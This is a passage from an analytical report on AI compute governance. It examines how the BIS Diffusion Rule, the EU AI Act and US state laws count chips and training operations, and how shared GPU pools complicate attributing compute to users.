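The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025 to control where advanced AI chips could go, dropped the idea of a cluster. Most of its limits apply to the total TPP of a company or country, regardless of how the chips are connected.

The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan and Germany, could receive chips with few limits. For China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence. Every other country had a cap on the chips that BIS would license to it between 2025 and 2027. (The rule's own term is "allocation", which here means something else.) Small purchases needed no licence, and companies that passed a security review, so-called validated end-users, had more generous limits of their own:

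| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Licence-free shipments to one customer in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap if the government gives assurances, at most | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 |

A country's three-year cap was thus about the size of one reportable cluster under the 2023 order, if one takes the order's 8-bit reading.

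The text describes the cap as a "cumulative installed base", but BIS planned to measure it by adding up the chips it had licensed to each country since the start of 2025. That sum would leave out installed chips that arrived before 2025, and it would include new chips as soon as they were licensed, even if they then spent a year in a warehouse. It also appears to leave out small purchases, which needed no licence.

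If the earlier example pool, with 10,000 H100s and 20 tenants, had been in a country with a cap, its aggregate TPP of 158 million would have used up a fifth of that cap. This would have been true whether the tenants were all local hospitals or all logged in from abroad, because the rule counted chips where they were installed. A neighbouring country whose companies rented the whole pool would have used up none of its own cap.

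This rule is clearer than the other two about who holds the chips. For the licence-free limit, the customer was the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a buyer couldn't get round the limit by ordering 1,700 H100s through each of ten subsidiaries. Operators mattered in two cases. An owner based in one of the partner countries could count a shipment against the limit of another company that would operate the chips. And if a validated end-user didn't operate its own chips, the operator also had to pass the review.

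The count mostly leaves out companies that rent chips. Suppose five unrelated companies each buy 1,600 H100s in a year under the licence-free limit, and one developer rents everything from all five. The developer can now use 8,000 chips, nearly five times the limit, yet its count is zero and all five owners have complied. The rule did restrict some uses, mainly training the most advanced models for companies from outside the partner countries. But it placed no general limit on renting and expressly allowed inference over the cloud. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

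Validated end-users would have had to send BIS an account of the chips at each facility twice a year. The account covered chips bought, approved for export, transferred and installed, with a separate entry for losses, failures and resale. Chips that had arrived but weren't yet installed counted towards the total. One class of these companies would also have had to send a list of current customers. This is the closest any of the three rules came to recording who uses a pool, but the list doesn't show how much each customer uses. A tenant with one GPU for an afternoon is listed the same way as a tenant with 2,000 for a year.

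Companies never had to send any of this. The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. On 13 May, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2025), the department announced that it would drop the rule, which it thought would have stifled American innovation. A GAO decision of May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), notes that the department said in the same announcement that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it a year and a half later as part of a new rule on remote access, as *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports. The new rule took effect on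 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The industry's objections

A month before the compliance date, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked the new administration to rethink the rule. The association's members earn more than 99% of the US semiconductor industry's revenue, so they had sales to lose, but several of their complaints are about how the rule counts chips, and readers can check those against its text.

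One complaint is that the same silicon could count several times. A separate BIS rule of January 2025 presumed that most wafers and dies (the uncut and cut silicon used to make chips) made with advanced processes were AI chips for data centres. If a wafer was made in one country, packaged in a second and tested in a third, each country's total would rise. In the association's worked example, hardware with a real TPP of 0.9 million adds 2.7 million to the countries' totals. Countries that package chips for others could therefore have filled their caps without gaining any data centres.

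The rule partly addressed this problem. It contained a licence exception for manufacturing, and BIS meant to add up only licensed items, so shipments under the exception shouldn't have entered the total. The association replies, in effect, that the exception was too narrow because it left out maintenance, repair and refurbishment. It adds that a packaging firm often couldn't have calculated the TPP, because for some designers' chips BIS didn't allow the firm to rely on the designer's specifications. The size of the error is unknown because BIS never published a country total. Still, the example shows that counting shipments at the border can place the same chip in three countries on one day, which a count of installed chips would not do.

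Failed chips cause a similar error. The association objects that the country caps made no allowance for one-for-one replacements when the existing exception for spare parts didn't apply. If a data centre replaced 500 broken H100s under new licences, another 500 chips would count against its country's cap, even though the country would have no more working chips than before the failures. The limits for validated companies, however, excluded chips lost to damage or failure.

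The association also objects that one hyperscaler (a very large cloud company) could fill a country's whole cap and leave nothing for other providers, and that buyers would rush to apply early and for more than they needed, partly to block competitors. A hyperscaler could have filled the cap only by buying under ordinary licences, because the rule didn't count chips toward a country's cap if the hyperscaler had validated status there. The association thinks the validated route had a different drawback, an oligopoly of large cloud companies. Sastry and colleagues had listed concentration of power among the risks of compute governance a year earlier.

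If the hyperscaler had rented all 49,900 H100s to local firms, the country would have had plenty of computing power from a single provider. If it had kept them for its own models, local firms would have had almost none, though the chip count would have been the same.

Two further objections seem to me weaker as criticisms of the count, though perhaps not as criticisms of the policy. The association calls the licence-free limit outdated because the TPP of some members' products had nearly quadrupled over two years.

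A chip four times as fast as an H100 would cut the allowance from 1,700 chips to about 425, but the customer would get the same amount of arithmetic, which is the purpose of a limit in TPP. Revising the limit periodically would address the underlying complaint that ordinary customers need more arithmetic every year. The association also finds it unfair that India and Luxembourg had the same cap, but that problem comes from where BIS set the limits and could have arisen with any unit of measurement.

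BIS had defended the rule in its preamble by saying that it addressed "only the starkest risks" at the frontier of AI development and left the vast majority of AI technology alone. The association calls this simply incorrect, since the controls applied regardless of use or cluster size. It is right on that narrow point, because a country's total TPP is the same whether 50,000 chips are in one training cluster or scattered over a thousand server rooms. The association adds at the end of its comments that people can use AI computing power without physical access to any chip, and that chip companies have no control over this.

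### Registries and limits on cluster size

Sastry and colleagues include an international registry of AI chips among four ways for governments to see more of AI development. The simplest registry would list each chip's owner and location, and owners would update the entry when they sold, moved or scrapped the chip. Pooling chips would not make this list less accurate, because a chip's owner and location rarely change.

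A registry can realistically record who owns a chip and where it is, but information about its current user has to come from the operator's own logs. In Ant Group's simulation of ModelLess, 1,100 cards each returned to their original model about 99 times a day, or about 109,000 returns in total. Each return follows a handover away from that model, so a registry that tracked current users would need more than 200,000 updates a day for this modest fleet.

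The facility accounts under the AI Diffusion Rule would have formed a partial registry of chips by quantity and type, but they disappeared with the rule. Individual governments may still build similar registries. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The import figures would count the chips arriving, and the power figures would give a rough check on whether they are running, since idle GPUs draw much less power than busy ones.

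Other proposals would limit the size of clusters or monitor large ones. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on chip-to-chip networking, which would cap how many chips can work together on one task. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would require clusters above a certain size to be monitored.

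Any such limit needs a definition of one cluster, and each of the three US rules suggests a different one. Suppose the limit for unmonitored clusters is 1,000 chips, and a company has 900 in each of five buildings. If location defines a cluster, as in the 2023 order, the company has five small clusters and no monitoring, even if one scheduler runs them all. If networking defines it, as in the 2024 draft, the company has one cluster of 4,500 chips unless it slows the connections between buildings. If ownership defines it, as in the AI Diffusion Rule, the company has 4,500 chips regardless of connection speed, but the same count applies to a company whose 4,500 GPUs each run a separate speech model and never exchange data.

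The choice matters more when the limit is low. BIS expected a limit of 10²⁰ operations per second to affect at most 15 companies, and such companies tend to run their largest training jobs on fixed blocks of chips. A limit of 1,000 chips would also cover university clusters and ordinary cloud pools, where a chip's users change by the hour and its owner may know little about what they are doing.

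## What do rules that count training runs measure?

Suppose three developers train the same language model on the same text. The first uses 10,000 H100s that it owns, and the second rents chips from three cloud companies. The third buys spot capacity, so its run is split into thousands of fragments. A device-based count gives 10,000 chips for the owner and zero for both renters. A count of the operations used in training gives nearly the same number for all three, because it depends on the size of the model and the amount of text.

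Several laws now use this count. The European Union sets the threshold for its strictest AI model duties at 10²⁵ operations, and California, New York and Illinois use 10²⁶. But developers have to calculate their own totals, and if they trained on a shared pool of chips, that can require records nobody kept.

### The case for counting jobs

The best argument for counting by job is that pooling chips doesn't change the count. Counting by job also puts the duties on whoever makes the model. A cloud company with 100,000 H100s that only run other people's chatbots trains nothing, so a training threshold doesn't apply to it. A developer that rents all its chips is still subject to the threshold. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, a company based anywhere in the world has duties once it puts a qualifying model on the EU market.

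In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains why it uses training compute as a criterion. Training compute combines the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the number of training examples into one figure, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considers it the most suitable criterion for now. Developers can also tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold because, according to a recital of the Act (one of the explanatory passages at its start), large training runs need a lot of planning and compute has to be allocated upfront.

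The main drawback of these rules is that outsiders can't observe how much compute a training run used. Chip sales leave records, but a finished model is only a file. Someone who obtains the file can count the model's parameters but can't tell how much text the developer trained it on.

### The thresholds in law

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it then classifies the model as one with systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. (The Act calls this company the "provider" of the model. It has nothing to do with a compute provider, so "developer" is the clearer word.)

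A developer can contest the presumption, but it has to prove that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have already dealt with the risk. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the same class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

A lower threshold, 10²³ operations, helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. It applies to models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. A model can exceed the threshold and still fall outside the definition. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

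These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU had amended the Act a week earlier. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments postpone duties for high-risk AI systems but not for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's online copy of the amended *Article 51* still gives the threshold as 10²⁵.

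US states have adopted the threshold that the revoked executive order of 2023 used for models. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) reports that the governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts such a run, so it must estimate the total in advance. It must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. If the company and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

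New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the heavier duties now depend on revenue instead of compute. The governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

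Illinois has since passed a similar act. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the main difference is an annual audit by an independent third party. Wilson Sonsini gives the starting dates.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Work that the law names | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and similar work before deployment | Applies; the Commission can impose fines |
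| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Applies |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Same as California | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois act | More than 10²⁶ | Original run and material modifications | Mostly starts 1 January 2027; plans and audits a year later |

### Two ways to estimate a training run

The Commission's guidelines allow developers to estimate their total operations by any method, and describe two. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip and utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

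The architecture method ignores the chips and works from the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training has a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, this gives

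**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the architecture method, the run takes 6 × 1.2 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU threshold.

The developer used 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million GPU-hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 2.56 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, so the hardware method gives 2.56 × 10²⁵ multiplied by the utilisation. The two methods agree if utilisation was 42%. A developer that didn't measure it has to guess:

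| Utilisation entered | Hardware estimate (operations) | Error as a share of the estimate | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 40% | No |
| 35% | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 20% | No |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | 5% | Yes |
| 42% | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | Under 1% | Yes |
| 50% | 1.28 × 10²⁵ | 16% | Yes |
| 95% | 2.44 × 10²⁵ | 56% | Yes |

The European Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The guesses of 35% and 50% both meet that standard, although one puts the model in the systemic-risk class and the other leaves it out. An estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ can be within the margin and still be on the wrong side of the threshold. A developer whose estimate is too low to require a notification must keep monitoring its use of compute. A developer that does notify must explain how it arrived at the total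 and give it to two significant figures, which is more precision than the margin supports.

Using the 95% in the last row is an easy mistake to make because common monitoring tools display "GPU utilisation" as the share of time the chip was doing anything at all, which is usually close to 100% in a training run. The formula requires the operations performed as a share of the peak, which is much lower. The guidelines call for the average percentage of GPU utilisation but do not define it.

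Mixing up number formats can cause an error of similar size. The guidelines count operations equally, whatever their precision. If the developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic but entered the H100's 16-bit speed, its estimate would be half the correct figure.

A smaller error arises because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The guidelines exclude this repeated work, but utilisation measured on the chips includes it, so the hardware method can give a total a third too high.

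The architecture method has problems too, because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Entering all the parameters in the formula gives 9 × 10²⁵ operations, nine times the threshold, while entering only those in use gives 4.5 × 10²⁴, less than half the threshold. The lower number is much closer to the arithmetic the chips perform. The Commission offers the formula only for some dense models, so the developer of a mixture of experts has to count the operations in one full pass and multiply by the number of passes.

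The formula also omits the work of relating each token to the others in its context, the stretch of text that the model reads at once. A footnote in the guidelines treats this work as negligible if the model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Every modern language model passes that test, since a few hundred thousand parameters would be enough even for a context of a million tokens. The footnote appears to be mistaken, because *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the guidelines cite for the formula, instead compares a twelfth of the number of tokens with the network's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For a network as wide as GPT-3, which has a width of 12,288, the omitted work is about 6% of the formula's total with a context of 8,192 tokens and 89% with 131,072. Developers usually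 keep such long contexts for a short final stage of training, so the error over a whole run tends to be smaller.

### What a developer has to add up

Pre-training, the long run in which a model learns from a large body of text, is only part of the total. Under the EU guidelines, the developer includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The figures in this example are invented, but they follow the European Commission's list of what to include and exclude. The model has 100 billion parameters:

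| Work | Operations | Counts towards the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| A larger model writes 2 trillion tokens of private training text; the developer keeps a tenth | 8 × 10²³ | Yes, including the discarded text |
| Fine-tuning on 50 billion tokens | 3 × 10²² | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: writing answers and training on some of them | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
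| Training a separate model to score the answers | 1 × 10²³ | No |
| Safety tests | 5 × 10²² | No |
| Abandoned experiments | 2 × 10²⁴ | No |

The items that count add up to about 1.04 × 10²⁵. Pre-training alone would have left the model 16% below the threshold, but the other stages brought it above.

The Commission expects developers to count any compute that directly changes a model's parameters. This includes the training steps in reinforcement learning, although the lists in the Act and the guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning. The answers that the model writes during this training are private synthetic data, and the guidelines include the compute used to generate such data, even for samples that are discarded. If a model writes 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

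The exclusion for abandoned experiments applies when the only benefit was what people learned from them. By that logic, an entire failed pre-training run wouldn't count either, provided the developer started again without reusing anything from it. If the developer started from the failed run's weights, it would have to include the compute that produced them.

Two other exclusions could matter more. Developers needn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. In the example, the developer could put its synthetic text online and reduce its total to 9.6 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. When a smaller model learns from the output of a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation, developers can also leave out the compute that trained the parent. A company could use 5 × 10²⁵ operations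 to train a parent, then transfer most of its skills to a small model with a total under 10²⁴. The strictest duties would apply to the parent if the company released it, but not to the small model unless the Commission designated it.

The US state laws have much shorter lists. The definitions in California and New York "include" the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but don't mention synthetic data, distillation or failed runs. Since the wording doesn't state that the list is complete, careful lawyers could reach different totals for the same model.

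The EU total can also grow after a model's release. The Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model's life and expects the company to monitor its compute throughout. Suppose a model has used 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations at release, and every month its developer spends another 1.5 × 10²³ on improving it. The model crosses the threshold in the sixth month, long after the pre-training chips have gone to other customers. (A company that modifies someone else's model faces a separate test.)

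The EU approach adds up a model's training operations across compute providers. If a developer performs 4 × 10²⁴ operations at each of three cloud companies, the model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, although each company has handled less than half the threshold. Only the developer can calculate that total. The interim test in the 2023 executive order, by contrast, counted a foreign customer's model only if it had trained on a single very large cluster, so it could miss training split across providers.

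### When the pool records only an allocation

To use the hardware method, a developer needs to know how much chip time went to each kind of work that counts. But the records of a shared pool may show only the developer's allocation under a contract or quota.

An allocation can greatly overstate the compute used for training. Suppose the developer of the 120-billion-parameter model had reserved its 10,000 H100s for 60 days, spent half of that time on pre-training, and used the rest for safety tests and experiments that it later abandoned. The reservation would total 14.4 million GPU-hours, or 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations at 42% utilisation, but training would account for only half of those operations. The tests and experiments ran on the same chips for the same customer, so the developer can't separate them from training using the provider's bill and needs its own scheduler's log.

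An allocation can also understate how much computing a team uses. If a HyperPod team with a quota of 32 chips borrows another 32 and trains on all 64 for a week, it uses 10,752 GPU-hours, but multiplying its quota by the hours in the week gives only 5,376. For the team that lent its chips, the same calculation gives 5,376 GPU-hours that it never used.

For jobs that change size, the Commission's instruction to calculate each period separately gives the right total if a log exists. A long run could consist of thousands of periods on a pool that resizes jobs every few minutes. The calculation isn't possible on time-sliced GPUs.

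Reinforcement learning is likely to be the hardest kind of training to count. Under a design like ModelLess, a model would generate some of its practice answers on borrowed GPUs, and the compute used to generate them counts towards the threshold. A developer that counted only its own allocation would miss that compute.

The architecture method avoids all these problems because the developer needs only the number of parameters and tokens, which its training software normally records. For answers the model generates during reinforcement learning, the developer can multiply the number of tokens generated by twice the number of parameters. The method also works better for estimating compute before training. The recital on planning assumes that developers allocate their compute upfront, but a developer using spot or elastic capacity may not know in advance how many chips it will get. It does know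 how large a model it intends to train and on how much text.

A developer on a shared pool would therefore do well to use the architecture method and check the result against chip time. A difference of more than about 30% would be a reason to look for a mistake. A compute provider can't do the same, because it usually knows the chip time but not the number of parameters or tokens.

### The dispute over thresholds

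Critics object that even an exact count of operations is a poor guide to danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker gives the best-known version of this argument in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and training methods let small models outperform older, larger ones, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She concludes that current thresholds are short-sighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. She recommends thresholds that change over time and risk measures that combine compute with other evidence.

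In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect proxy, but defend thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They argue that compute suits this purpose better than the alternatives because it correlates with capabilities, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They think that tests of those models, not a compute threshold alone, should then determine which safeguards the models need.

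So the disagreement is partly about what the threshold is for. If crossing it led directly to a ban, Hooker's objections would be very hard to answer, because many harmless models would be banned and some dangerous ones wouldn't. A false alarm does much less harm when it leads to a notification and some tests. Dangerous models that never reach the threshold are a problem either way, and distillation makes such models easier to produce.

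The EU's version is close to a first filter in this sense, since a developer can argue for an exemption and the Commission can add a smaller model. California's is more rigid. A mediocre model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model, and a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ isn't. In the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced by AGORA, legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. California's duties are fairly light, which makes it more tolerable to include a model wrongly, but doesn't help with dangerous models that the definition misses.

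The revenue test in the state laws further limits which developers must meet every requirement. A start-up with revenues of $200 million that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, so it must publish a transparency report and report incidents. It needn't publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, even though the same model would be just as dangerous if a larger company had trained it. Legislators in California wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but the exemption also covers small companies at the frontier, such as this one.

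Another objection has become more pressing since 2024. Developers now get better answers by letting a model work for longer on each question, which adds operations at inference but not to the training total. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 500 tokens to answer one question and 500,000 tokens of reasoning to answer another. The longer answer takes a thousand times as much arithmetic, about 10¹⁷ operations, and may solve a problem that the short one couldn't, but the model's training count stays the same.

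In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that if the extra inference mostly happens when people use the model, it could derail AI governance based on training thresholds. He thinks the effects are harder to predict if it mostly happens inside the developer's own training process. The EU guidelines partly cover the second case, because they count the text that a model writes for its own training. They don't cover the first, because a count of a training run can't include later use of the model.

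Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to identify which models to test, and that a regulator can then test them with as much inference as a determined user could buy. This works only for models above the threshold, and it requires a lot of inference capacity, which an access-based count would measure better than a training total.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training compute grows. If training compute kept doubling every six months after the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, a model would need about 3 × 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2026 to hold the same relative position as a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in June 2024. The fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced, though their providers can contest the presumption. The European Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation,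 and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but its copy of the article as amended to July 2026 still has the original number.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The criteria in the text that AGORA reproduces include how early a developer can tell whether the definition covers its model, how simple that is to determine, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, at least for dense models well away from the threshold.

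Heim and Koessler are more optimistic about verifying training compute than current practice justifies. The European Commission estimated the training compute of eight existing models for its guidelines, six from the number of parameters and tokens and two from GPU-hours listed in model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with their models. For both models with GPU-hours, the Commission had to assume a utilisation of 50%. Assuming 30% instead would lower its estimate for one of them from 6.5 × 10²³ to about 4 × 10²³ operations. An outsider can do this arithmetic quickly, but only if the developer has published accurate numbers.

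## How can shared capacity be attributed to one user?

A compute provider rarely knows how many parameters a customer's model has, but it can usually tell from its scheduler's log how many chips the customer held and when. Reasonable methods of turning that log into a usage figure can differ by a factor of eight for the same customer. Research computing centres have long faced this problem, because their users share supercomputers and the centres have to decide whose job runs next. They are the best-documented precedent because they publish their charging rules in detail.

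Suppose a cloud company has a pool of 4,000 H100s. One customer is guaranteed 500 and may borrow idle chips up to a total of 2,000. In a 30-day month, it holds 500 chips for 27 days and 2,000 for the other three.

| Method | Formula | Result for this customer |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed quota | Chips promised in the contract | 500 chips |
| Time-averaged chips | Sum of (chips × hours held) ÷ hours in the period | 650 chips |
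| Peak | Most chips held at any one moment | 2,000 chips |
| GPU-hours | Sum of (chips × hours held) | 468,000 GPU-hours |
| Weighted GPU-hours | Sum of (chips × hours held × weight of the chip model) | 468,000, if an H100 has a weight of 1 |
| Operations performed | GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation | 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation |

The customer used 500 × 27 + 2,000 × 3 = 19,500 chip-days, which is an average of 650 chips over 30 days, or 468,000 GPU-hours. An official who thought the customer had access to the whole pool would count 4,000 chips, although the contract caps it at half that number. The choice of measure can have legal consequences. The National Law Review reports that the US remote-access rule has a limit of 12 million aggregate TPP. That equals about 758 H100s, which is more than the customer's average but less than its peak of 2,000.

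### Quotas and peaks

The guaranteed quota is the easiest of these numbers to check because it is in the contract before the month begins and stays the same however often the scheduler moves the customer's jobs. AWS's *Policies*, a guide to the sharing rules in HyperPod, advises administrators to keep total quotas within the cluster's capacity. If they do, adding up the quotas won't count more capacity than the cluster has.

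But a quota doesn't include borrowed chips, which made up 1,500 of the 2,000 that the customer held during its burst. AWS lets administrators cap a team's borrowing at up to 10,000% of its quota, so a team with a quota of eight chips could borrow 800 more and still count as a user of eight. *Administer Cluster Quotas*, part of the guide to Kueue, an open-source program that queues jobs on Kubernetes, includes a sample setup in which two tenants have a quota of zero for one type of processor and borrow all they use of it from a shared queue. If a law counted guaranteed quotas, a customer near the limit would have good reason to ask for a contract that replaced guaranteed chips with borrowed ones.

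A peak count does include the burst. It also helps indicate how large a training run the customer could do, because a run that needs 2,000 chips at once can't go ahead on 500. But it leaves out time. A customer that holds 2,000 chips for one hour has the same peak as a customer that holds them all month and uses 720 times as many GPU-hours. Charging by the peak therefore favours customers with steady demand over those who need many chips for an afternoon.

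The measured peak also depends on how often the provider takes a reading. If a customer holds 2,000 chips for 20 minutes and 500 for the rest of the hour, a log of hourly averages shows 1,000. Some people may also use "peak" to mean the most chips the contract allows. Both meanings give 2,000 in the example, but in a quiet month the customer might hold at most 500 chips while the contract still allowed 2,000.

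### GPU-years as an average

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs the national research computing platform with regional partners, awards researchers computing time in GPU-years. According to the Alliance's *Allocations and compute scheduling*, an award is a target for a group's average use of machines it shares with other groups, rather than a set of particular GPUs reserved for that group. A group with ten GPU-years could in principle use ten GPUs all year, or twenty for six months and none for the other six.

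To steer each group towards its target, the scheduler compares the group's recent use with that target, then moves groups below target up the queue and groups above target down. When few others are waiting, a group can run well above its target, and the only consequence is a lower priority for a while. It could end the year having used more than its award, although the Alliance considers this unlikely because demand is high.

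The award doesn't guarantee the full amount either, so a group awarded ten GPU-years may use more or less than that. If the clusters are down for a week, groups don't get that time back. The Alliance also warns that groups are less likely to reach their targets if they work in bursts or put off their work until late in the year.

Averages suit customers with bursts, because quiet weeks dilute busy ones. The customer in the example never held 650 chips at any moment. Its average also depends heavily on the period that someone picks:

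| Period | Average number of chips |
|---|---|
| The three days of the burst | 2,000 |
| A week that includes the burst | 1,143 |
| The month | 650 |
| A year with no other burst | 512 |

The last row works well for dividing a machine fairly, since the customer took only slightly more than its 500 chips over the year. But in those three days, the customer could have performed about 2 × 10²³ operations at 40% utilisation, twice the EU's threshold for general-purpose models.

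### GPU-hours and the case against them

GPU-hours are a total, so they can't be diluted the way an average can. If each chip has one user at a time, customers' totals add up to no more than the pool could supply. Providers can also break the total down. AWS's *Usage reporting for cost attribution in SageMaker HyperPod* gives the example of a team that used 200 GPU-hours, 170 from its own quota and 30 on borrowed chips. A more detailed report lists individual tasks, including those the scheduler interrupted. For the customer in the pool of 4,000, the same kind of breakdown would be 360,000 GPU-hours within its quota and 108,000 borrowed.

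The total doesn't show how many chips worked at the same time. The customer could have reached 468,000 GPU-hours with 4,000 chips in less than five days or with 53 chips in a year. GPU-hours also count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one. Sfiligoi, Schultz and colleagues consider this untenable in *The anachronism of whole-GPU accounting*. Their evidence comes from physics, but the argument applies to any pool with several GPU models.

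IceCube is a neutrino observatory in the ice at the South Pole. Physicists simulate the paths of many photons through the ice to understand its optical properties. GPUs do most of the computation, but CPU cores must first calculate the photons' starting properties, and that part of the program can't make good use of more than two cores. As GPUs became faster, they spent more time waiting for the CPU.

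Sfiligoi and colleagues timed two IceCube workflows on 14 models of NVIDIA GPU, some in a shared academic cluster and some in Google's cloud. One workflow was precise, and the other saved time by making the photons' targets larger. Each workflow consisted of thousands of independent jobs with slightly different inputs, so they compared average times.

On the precise workflow, an old Quadro M8000 finished two jobs a day, while an A100 (the generation before the H100) finished 23 when it ran seven at once. On the faster workflow, the same two chips finished 1.9 and 19.3 jobs an hour. One GPU-hour can thus produce ten times as much science as another. Sfiligoi and colleagues add that old chips aren't obsolete. In Google's cloud, an interruptible K80 cost $0.91 a day and a V100 cost $17.76. By their timings, the K80 finished nearly five times as many of the faster jobs per dollar, so spending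 would also have been a poor measure of output.

Accounting becomes less accurate when jobs share a GPU. An A100 in Google's cloud finished 4.3 of the faster jobs an hour when it ran them one at a time, and 19.3 when it ran seven at once. That is about 4.5 times as many, although each job took 22 minutes instead of 14. If the accounting system records 22 minutes of GPU time for every job, the seven jobs add up to 154 minutes on a chip that ran for only 22.

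The number of jobs needed to fill a GPU ranged from one to seven, depending on both the GPU and the rest of the server. Google's servers had slow processor cores, and splitting each A100 in two raised output on the precise workflow from 11.8 to 19.3 jobs a day. The academic cluster had faster cores, so its A100s already completed 19.3 jobs a day without sharing, and splitting them lowered this slightly to 18.4. Speed was about the same whether the hardware, the cloud software or the job scheduler divided the GPU.

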